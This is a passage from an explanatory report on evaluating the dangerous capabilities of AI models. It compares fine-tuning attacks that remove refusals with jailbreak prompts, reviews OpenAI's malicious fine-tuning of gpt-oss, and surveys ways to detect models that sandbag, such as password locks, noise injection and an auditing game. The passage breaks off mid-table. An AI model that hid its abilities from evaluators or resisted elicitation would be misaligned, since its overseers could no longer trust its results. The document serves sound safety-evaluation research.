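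Research on those workings gives limited support to the idea of a common flaw. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (*No Two Devils Alike*, 2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful instruction, beginning the reply in a refusing tone, and completing the refusal. They found that two fine-tuning attacks on a Llama 2 chat model damaged this process in different ways. Che and colleagues cite this work when they warn that input-space and tampering attacks may have limited similarity. Different kinds of jailbreak prompts may not share a mechanism either. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, and the classifiers generalised poorly from one kind of jailbreak to another.

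Some later evidence, however, suggests that vulnerability to prompts may have a fairly simple structure across many models, not just versions of one. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) mapped 79 models in only a few dimensions, based on how they respond, and predicted from a model's position how easily prompts would jailbreak it. The work did not include tampering, so it does not show that changes to weights would reveal the same structure.

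### Where prompts did better

A complete search over both prompts and changes to the model would find at least as much capability as a search over prompts alone. Actual tests are incomplete, so they can find less. Che and colleagues fine-tuned each model and then asked the questions in the usual way, without searching for a better prompt for the fine-tuned version. A good prompt on the unchanged model could therefore reveal more capability than fine-tuning did.

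On the original Llama model, the best input-space attack raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. The original model is not among the 65, so the figure of 64 out of 65 does not include this result. In the refusal experiment, fine-tuning beat the best of the five input-space attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model trained to comply with any request.

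In both exceptions, the model had no relevant safeguard to remove. Fine-tuning's advantage seems to come from undoing suppression. When nothing is suppressed, a short training run has little to restore, while careful prompting may help the model use what it knows. This matters for closed models because an attacker's gains depend on good prompting as well as on the absence of refusals. Testing a fine-tuned model with plain questions may give a cautious estimate of the harm from a broken safeguard and still underestimate what a skilled user could get.

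A more serious exception is Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The tampering attacks did not generally outperform it in the refusal experiment. Che and colleagues note that Cascade is among the strongest attacks available and that their own tests allowed only one turn. This explains the result, but it also means that a tampering test that takes little compute can fall short of a good attack that uses only prompts. Evaluators could reduce this risk by running their best prompts and conversations on both the tampered and original models and reporting the highest score.

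An estimate from tampering on one task may not carry over to another. The models' scores on a separate UK AI Security Institute test of hazardous biology knowledge correlated with their WMDP scores at r = 0.64. Che and colleagues removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP accuracy could predict and checked whether tampering results explained the rest. Apart from pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, they explained little of it. The researchers conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks without being informative about new tasks. A developer who tampers with a model and tests its biology knowledge therefore learns little about its skill at hacking.

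### How far the sample can support the claim

The figure of 64 out of 65 is less certain than it seems because the 65 results are not independent. Eight versions saved from the same training run resemble one another closely, and all the runs started from the same model. If the results were independent, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 93%. If each unlearning method counts as one trial, and all eight as successes, the same calculation rules out only rates below about 69%, and it still assumes that the eight methods are typical of the safeguards developers will use. Che and colleagues acknowledge the lack of independence and say that they give p-values only as a guide to the shape of the data, not as formal tests.

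They justify using a single base model by saying that it let them study the model in depth, but accept that other models may behave differently. Hossain and colleagues found evidence of such differences when they compared models before and after the developers' own post-training. After tampering, the post-trained versions of Qwen3 were generally less harmful than their base versions, while the post-trained versions in the Llama 3 family were more harmful, mostly because they gave better answers. A pattern observed only in Llama models could therefore easily be reversed in other models.

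Che and colleagues also required each input-space attack, like the perturbation attacks, to find a single addition that would work for any question. Two of the five input-space attacks were designed to work on one prompt at a time and had to be modified. A real attacker can rewrite each request as often as necessary. The input-space attacks also had only 64 sample questions to work with, while the fine-tuning attacks learned from biology papers. Both conditions make it easier for fine-tuning to outperform the input-space attacks.

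Closed models rely heavily on refusal training, and multiple-choice questions rarely trigger refusals. The experiment's 65 unlearned models therefore provide a lot of evidence about a safeguard that matters less for most closed models. The evidence about refusal comes from nine models. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation among them, but this is less surprising because nine rows of centred data can contain at most eight patterns. Tampering also showed no clear correlation with the five input-space attacks. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of models. They may be right, but their finding that tampering correlated well with Cascade depends on the same nine models.

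### Tests on larger models

Later work has extended parts of the case. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 without much loss of general ability. Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

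These results confirm that fine-tuning is a powerful way to remove refusals, but they do not show that it predicts whether prompt attacks will succeed, because the study included no input-space attacks. They also suggest that tampering scores may be hard to use for ranking models. The worst-case scores of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all fell between 0.86 and 0.90, while prompt attacks tend to produce far more uneven results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 prompt attacks on ten models and found that even newer and stronger models could resist most of them and fail badly against a few. Each attack succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. When nearly every model gets the same high tampering score, the score cannot account for these differences.

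*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication on large closed models, which it tested through the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Jailbreak prompts had limited effect on the unmodified models, but the strongest form of fine-tuning brought nearly all of them close to the maximum StrongREJECT score. Prompts that worked better on an unmodified model also tended to produce a more harmful model when the researchers built the fine-tuning around them. This supports a link between vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to fine-tuning in systems much larger than Llama-3-8B. However, the link comes from comparing different prompts on the same model, while Che and colleagues compared different models, so it doesn't show which model is safest. Murphy and colleagues also caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts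 that were effective without fine-tuning.

None of these studies tests the central prediction on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3-8B can do this, but Murphy and colleagues turned the feature off to match the other models. Reasoning could change the comparison in either direction. A reasoning model might detect a manipulative prompt that a simpler model would miss, or a conversation might lead it step by step to an answer that brief fine-tuning would not bring out.

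### Reading the estimate for a closed model

For a closed model, the two kinds of test are most useful together. The best prompt found so far gives a lower limit, since users can certainly do that much. The tampering result suggests an upper limit, although Cascade and the original Llama model show that it can be too low. With representation rerouting, the lower limit is 28% and the suggested upper limit is 66%, which leaves the risk from prompts uncertain. An untried prompt might bring out much of what fine-tuning did, but there may be no such prompt, or the fine-tuning may have taught the model some of the answers. It would be much more reassuring if both figures were low and close together.

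However, a developer who treated 66% as the likely result of a prompt attack might withhold a useful model or spend heavily on protections against something no prompt can do. Tampering tests also assess only the model, without the filters, monitoring and account bans that surround a closed model when it is offered as a service. Che and colleagues accept that it is not yet clear how to turn such results into practical recommendations.

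Casper goes further in the talk and proposes that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for closed models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. He argues that whenever a model has a harmful capability, fine-tuning has proved at least as good as any other way of eliciting it. The results for Cascade and the original Llama model contradict the strict form of that claim, but it is more accurate as a rule of thumb for models with safeguards.

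Few models could currently support such a case. One exception is the set of models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, using data from which they had removed hazardous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Under the definition that Greenblatt and colleagues use, an answer obtained this way does not show a capability, but the user would still get the answer, and a fine-tuning test would not have detected this risk.

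The choice of tests also affects what developers build. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that without common tampering evaluations, developers have an incentive to use superficial safeguards that look good in assessments. Their warning concerns open models, but developers of closed models have the same incentive if their models are tested only with known prompts. Testing with fine-tuning alone would create a similar incentive to defend only against fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simpler techniques, which involve no training, still worked on models hardened against fine-tuning, with success rates from 16% to 96%. Once developers train their models to pass a particular tampering test, its results may no longer be cautious.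 Casper and colleagues list how to choose modifications for a worst-case estimate as an unsolved problem.

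## The case for imitating the strongest attacker before weights are released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can fine-tune the model, so evaluators no longer have to argue that fine-tuning predicts what prompts can do. On this view, evaluators should test the most dangerous model that a capable attacker could make from those weights.

The main example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, note that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated misuse by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Because a determined attacker would modify the released version first, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They called this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

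One reason to imitate a strong attacker rather than a typical one is that a single skilled team can alter a model and share it with people who couldn't do the work themselves. A strong attacker can also do anything with the weights that a weak one can, so if the strong attacker's version stays below a danger threshold, evaluators don't need to test weaker attackers. If it crosses the threshold, they still have to find out how many people have the skill and money to repeat the work.

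For a closed model, it matters whether fine-tuning restores old knowledge or teaches something new, because users who have only prompts cannot train the model. An attacker who holds the weights benefits either way, so OpenAI's team tried to teach gpt-oss as much as it could.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the skill to retrain gpt-oss and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch. That upper limit makes sense because a group that could build such a model would gain little from the release.

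The limit is less clear than it looks because it depends mostly on skill, which is much harder to quantify than a budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker could therefore pay for such a training run but would lack the expertise, the data and the money for all the experiments that come before a successful one.

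OpenAI's own researchers acted as the attacker, with the reinforcement learning system the company uses to train its reasoning models. Few outsiders had a system as good in 2025. Wallace and colleagues add that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the training data. The test therefore probably overstated what most attackers could achieve at the time of release.

OpenAI's method did not cover everyone who might make the model more dangerous. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Such a company would mean no harm, but it might have more resources than the assumed attacker. OpenAI treated that case as out of scope.

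### Training for compliance and for ability

Anti-refusal training reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly 0%. With some adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

To improve its biology capabilities, the model practised web research and trained on specialist questions. It also learned to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it trailed human experts most on this task in early tests. In cybersecurity, it trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a flaw in a program or system to retrieve hidden text.

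OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this area out. They judged that gpt-oss was far from dangerous in this area and that modest further training was unlikely to change that, because the model had already trained on many software and research tasks.

### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests of its own. The expert scores in the table come from people with doctorates in relevant fields, apart from the first, which is approximate.

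| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, about level with other open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that depend on experience or contacts in the field | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
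| ProtocolQA | Corrections to errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Corrections to errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above other open models |

The results on the long-form questions are the best argument for testing an altered model. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert score. A developer who tested only the released version could have reported a perfect safety result for a model that contained much of the relevant knowledge.

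Removing refusals mattered much less on the other three tests, because their questions concern ordinary laboratory skills and the released model rarely refused them. Any gain had to come from better knowledge, better reasoning or the web browser. Even with practice aimed specifically at finding errors in procedures, the model did not reach the expert score on ProtocolQA.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of the four tests and one percentage point above it on tacit knowledge. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card's results for the final release, o3 scored higher on tacit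 knowledge too.

Results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, make the gap look smaller. It helped run four more tests, including one on virology and one on knowledge only a few specialists have. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual red-teaming. After that broader assessment, according to OpenAI, it placed gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth. The claim that the altered model was weaker than o3 therefore depends partly on which tests one counts.

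Using more compute to answer each multiple-choice question, by running several copies of the model independently and taking their most common answer, did not improve the scores.

### What less biology data did

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. If this weakened the model, an attacker might have easily reversed the effect by supplying the missing material. To check for this weakening, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks but was trained on the larger amount of biology material. They first gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

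The two models did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the data gave no easy protection. They suggest, more tentatively, that an attacker may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

The second inference is weaker. A model trained on half of a large collection may have learned most of what it would have learned from the other half, whereas documents that OpenAI removed entirely could contain facts found nowhere else in the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues themselves list restoring those documents as a possible way to get further gains. The two models also differ in more than their biology data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that data. In a better-controlled comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without hazardous biology data and found that filtering gave lasting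 protection. Removing a subject entirely may have a different effect from reducing the amount of data about it.

### Results in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence, such as finding a badly configured server, stealing login details from it and using them to reach another machine. They classed four of the five as easy. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. OpenAI expected a human professional could complete all five.

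This is partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. Even after training with it, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

The remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints, dropped promising approaches and sometimes gave up and guessed. Wallace and colleagues see these as general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. Since gpt-oss had already had extensive training on such tasks, they were not surprised that a few hundred more exercises made little difference. A better attack might come from managing the agent's time and memory from outside, which could improve its hacking without teaching it anything about hacking.

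A patient attacker can also try again. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 12 attempts. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much the attempts differ. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so further attempts add less. If p were 20%, for example, solving 75% of the challenges would take seven independent attempts, but about 367 attempts with an α of 0.31.

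Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They point out that how much this number matters depends on the attacker. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can run hundreds of attempts unnoticed, but someone trying to break into a live system probably cannot. The estimate is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so it is better evidence of diminishing returns from retrying than of the exact number.

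### How OpenAI used the results

OpenAI tested whether malicious fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. The company first confirmed that the unaltered model was below High in all three fields it tracks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the tests of the fine-tuned versions and concluded that those versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity either.

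OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether the release would substantially advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most of the biology tests some existing open model already scored near the altered gpt-oss. The timing of other companies' releases affected this answer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and comparisons with them supported OpenAI's conclusion. SecureBio, the outside evaluator, had finished its analysis by then, so it had compared gpt-oss only with the earlier, weaker open models.

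Much of the case for placing the altered gpt-oss below High in biology rests on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the altered gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, so gpt-oss should be below High as well. This reasoning holds only if the judgement about o3 was sound, and METR observed that o3 already beat the expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of 108 short questions about laboratory errors, which was therefore especially important in deciding whether both models were below High.

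The High threshold was also close. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. OpenAI could monitor how people used ChatGPT agent and add safeguards later, but it would be able to do neither with gpt-oss once the weights were released.

### Which way the weak points push

OpenAI lacked the capacity to maliciously fine-tune each rival open model, and it ran these models without a web browser in its own tests. When they refused the long-form questions, it used jailbreaks, which can lower the quality of an answer. These differences make gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was, so the finding that it added little is conservative in this respect. They do not affect the finding about the High level, which concerns the capabilities of gpt-oss alone.

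OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whichever rival did best on each test. No single open model was consistently ahead, and Wallace and colleagues found that the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest. An attacker who needed several skills at once could therefore have gained more from gpt-oss than the test-by-test comparison implies. How easy a model is to run also matters, but OpenAI did not measure it. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while models such as DeepSeek R1 need several.

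The attack was also limited to the tools of August 2025, so its result understates what later attackers with better tools could do. Wallace and colleagues note that the scores might have been higher even then. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used simple arrangements of tools, although earlier research had improved results by dividing the work among several cooperating agents. OpenAI's model card accordingly describes its capture-the-flag scores as likely lower bounds on what the model can do. The "worst case" in the study's title is therefore the worst that one very capable team found with one budget at one time.

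OpenAI has become better at producing dangerous skills in a model since it played the attacker against gpt-oss. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the still higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity. These models are closed, and their scores do not change what gpt-oss can do. But if OpenAI repeated the study with its current methods, the result could be higher, and it is too late to withdraw the gpt-oss weights.

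OpenAI judged its own model, and of the evaluation's weaknesses this is the one most likely to have favoured release. It chose the attacker, the tests and the threshold, and it had a commercial interest in the result. METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that its decisions are holistic, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them. The published expert scores are also hard to interpret. The model card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score on ProtocolQA and 42% as their median, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Without the criteria, readers can check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but they cannot tell how close it came to the level that would have counted against release.

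### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial in which OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and they could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

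Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance and retested all the models. It strengthened the attack by adding the training on laboratory errors, and it added a new test whose answers were not already on the internet. It also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. One reviewer wanted ProtocolQA removed from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that nothing else measured the same skill.

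METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. By its own count, OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven suggestions for stronger elicitation but only two of its six for additional tests. This is understandable with a release approaching, but stronger elicitation only guards against underestimating the model on the chosen tests. It cannot reveal a danger that those tests leave out.

METR's review was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could implement within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It reports that this process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. The reviewers improved the attack and clarified its description, but it was OpenAI that judged the result acceptable.

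### Later open-weight releases

OpenAI has had few occasions to repeat the exercise. In October 2025, it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss adapted for content moderation. The adapted version offers an attacker little that is new, since anyone who wanted to misuse the model's knowledge could start from gpt-oss. OpenAI's list of releases from July 9 to November 4, 2026 contains no open-weight model.

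The survey by Paskov and colleagues indicates that other developers have been slow to adopt anything comparable. Casper and colleagues also find little research on safety tools designed specifically for open-weight models.

Cost is one likely obstacle. To imitate an attacker with a seven-figure budget, a developer needs a similar budget, experts in the dangerous domains and a training system at least as good as the attacker's. OpenAI had all of these before it began testing. A smaller developer could run a cheaper test, but a low score would then reflect the developer's resources more than the model's capabilities, and a better-funded group could download the weights and continue where the developer stopped.

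## The case for tampering as a check on models that hide their abilities

OpenAI's testers could assume that gpt-oss was performing about as well as it could on the tasks it did not refuse, but this assumption is unsafe for a model that may be sandbagging. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, so there may be no refusals to remove. Some researchers argue that the best remedy is to train the model on the task that the evaluation measures. If the model already has the ability, a small amount of training on correct answers should reveal it.

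Evaluators would not need to know why a model was underperforming to use tampering. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause underperformance by accident, for instance through shallow unlearning. Accidental cases are the easiest to find in existing models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models after unlearning had been used on their cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

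### Locks with a known answer

To test the remedy, researchers need models that hide an ability of known size. Natural examples are rare, and when one turns up, nobody knows how much of the ability is still hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by building password-locked models. They trained a model on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and on a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The score with the password shows the true ability, and the score without it is what an unsuspecting evaluator would see. Researchers can then try an elicitation method without using the password and calculate how much of the gap it closes:

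share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 42% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU questions. On the first three, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples.

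The likely reason is the length of the answers. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains hundreds of tokens, and a weak model would have written many of them differently. Learning to produce that text pushes the model towards competent work in general. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, so it carries at most two bits of information. If the answer to a single example is C, training can fit it by making C more likely, without making the model more accurate on other questions.

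The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their true ability, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

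Training on one category of problems also usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective.

### When testers can only grade the answers

When nobody can write a good demonstration but testers can still recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. One version of the experiment ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems and then trained on the best 64 answers.

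This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, but it did poorly in mathematics. The locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, so it produced hardly any correct solutions for the training to reward. The method depends sharply on how often the model succeeds at the start. A round of 640 attempts will almost certainly contain a correct solution if the model solves 1% of problems, but the chance falls to about 6% if it solves 0.01%.

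Adding demonstrations of middling quality often helped the model reach a high score in fewer steps. A tester who has a few imperfect demonstrations should therefore use them before relying on rewards alone.

### Adding noise

Noise injection, which adds small random numbers to the weights, needs no demonstrations at all. It can work if whatever suppresses an ability is more fragile than the ability itself. Tice and colleagues, who introduced the test in December 2024, used this measure:

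improvement ratio = best score with noise / original score

A ratio of 1.5 would mean that the best score with noise was 50% higher than the original score. Tice and colleagues found that noise could raise the scores of models that had been told or fine-tuned to underperform, and that this improvement distinguished them from ordinary models across several models and datasets.

A ratio slightly above 1 is not a reason to suspect a model, because the formula takes the best of several scores and some will be high by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 50% and a tester measures it ten times on 100 questions. If the results vary independently, the best score will typically be about 58%, which gives a ratio of about 1.15 even though the model is hiding nothing. Testers therefore need enough questions to keep chance variation small, and a control that goes through the same number of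 trials.

### The auditing game

Researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators would do without that knowledge. In the game that Taylor and colleagues describe, a red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest. Both sandbagging models had passwords, so the red team could prove they had the hidden abilities. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe.

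The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models, using up to 16 demonstrations per task from a stronger model. To win, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging as at least 90% for each sandbagging model and no more than 50% for each honest one.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before training | After training | Verdict |
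|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Wrong, then right |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% | Right, then wrong |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% | Wrong, then right |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% | Wrong both times |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% | Wrong both times |

Before training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly and said that only Cedar should be deployed. With training, it classified two correctly. The team's percentages are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

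The final count understates how useful training was. For each task it had time to cover, the blue team fine-tuned the model on one transcript of a correct solution. Cedar's scores rose sharply across the evaluations, always exceeding the level its password unlocked, and the blue team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this training after the game, a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have persuaded the blue team.

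However, the password raised Oak's score on those exercises by only 13 points. By the formula for password-locked models, training recovered about 270% of the hidden ability, so most of the gain must have come from something other than undoing the lock. The demonstration may have helped Oak use an ability that Oak did not fully use even with the password, or it may have taught Oak something. Distinguishing these explanations requires different controls. In either case, the gain shows that the original score was too low, but it greatly overstates how much Oak was sandbagging.

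Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the weaker model that the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on one set of reasoning puzzles. Most models rose to near 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

### Training that did not help

Training on a demonstration revealed hidden abilities only when the demonstration came from a suitable task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a reasoning puzzle raised its puzzle score by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged. The blue team had already correctly identified Oak as hiding its abilities, but became less suspicious after training it on puzzles and programming had no effect on hacking.

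Greenblatt and colleagues saw unlocking spread from one subject to another when all the subjects were locked, and Cedar fits that pattern. Oak's result is consistent with this finding, since Oak was locked on only one kind of task and training on the others had no lock to undo. Evaluators who suspect selective sandbagging therefore have to train on every dangerous task they intend to measure, which takes a lot of resources for long exercises that use tools.

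Anti-refusal training did not help with either model. It cut refusals to nearly zero, but scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies had some success with this method, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test questions. So if a developer removes a model's refusals and its scores barely change, the model may still be sandbagging.

Adding noise also gave disappointing results. After the game, the researchers found an average improvement ratio of 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. The average difference is statistically significant, but it is too small and inconsistent for judging a single model. Models that had only been told to underperform typically had ratios of about 2, so the early results for noise may largely reflect how shallow the sandbagging was. The method also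 needs many runs at different noise levels, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long task.

### Why removal is easier than detection

Evaluators can remove sandbagging without finding out which models were sandbagging. To detect it, they must also avoid flagging honest models, but the gains from training overlap too much between the two groups. Under the rules of the game, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. Baobab, an honest model, gained exactly 10 points from training.

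When sandbagging is uncommon, a test can catch every sandbagging model and still flag mostly honest ones. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which 4 are sandbagging, and flag any model that gains 10 points or more from training. They catch all 4, but one in eight of the 96 honest models also gains that much, so they flag 12 honest models too. Only a quarter of the 16 flagged models are sandbagging.

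Now suppose the same evaluators only want to know which models need stronger protections, and the threshold is a score of 60%. Training raises an honest model's score from 52% to 62% and a sandbagging model's from 45% to 80%. Both models now score above the threshold, so both need the protections, whatever the reason for their low original scores. The false alarms no longer matter, except that evaluators may impose protections on an honest model that learned the last few points during the test.

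Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the evaluation task, without waiting for evidence of sandbagging. This is sensible advice for measuring an ability, but if a model was underperforming deliberately, its developer still has reason to distrust its behaviour on every task the evaluators did not train it on, including safety work. Taylor and colleagues also want better detection of sandbagging, so that researchers can check whether elicitation is succeeding and coordinate a response if a model is deceiving its evaluators.

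### Whether real concealment would give way as easily

The main objection is that researchers have mostly tested tampering on models that they themselves trained to hide abilities. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, answering well if the password is present and badly otherwise. If a model hides an ability for its own reasons, its behaviour might depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models had just been specially trained to do the task well, so the strong behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover.

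They tested part of this worry with very small models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some were fine-tuned to add the lock after they had learned the task, and others learned the task and the lock together from the start. The second group took two to four times as much data to unlock. Small amounts of data were still enough to unlock every model, but these models are very different from one that has developed its own reasons to underperform.

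Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of this objection in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They found that simple prompting, or training on ordinary chat replies unrelated to the task, was enough to elicit the hidden knowledge from several earlier kinds of test model. If almost any method works on a test model, a success is little evidence that the method is good. They therefore want test models that resist elicitation but can be shown to have the hidden knowledge. Without evidence that the knowledge is there, a failure would be just as uninformative.

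*Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that models could be trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although training on supervised examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

Fine-tuning does not always recover hidden abilities, even when the method of hiding them is simple. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on models that had only been told to underperform and on models with a trained-in password. The table gives accuracy after each method, and its figures are comparable only within a column. The first column is for MMLU, where the model scored 24% before any intervention.

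| Method | Mistral-24B, told to underperform | Password-locked Mistral, base | Password-locked Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
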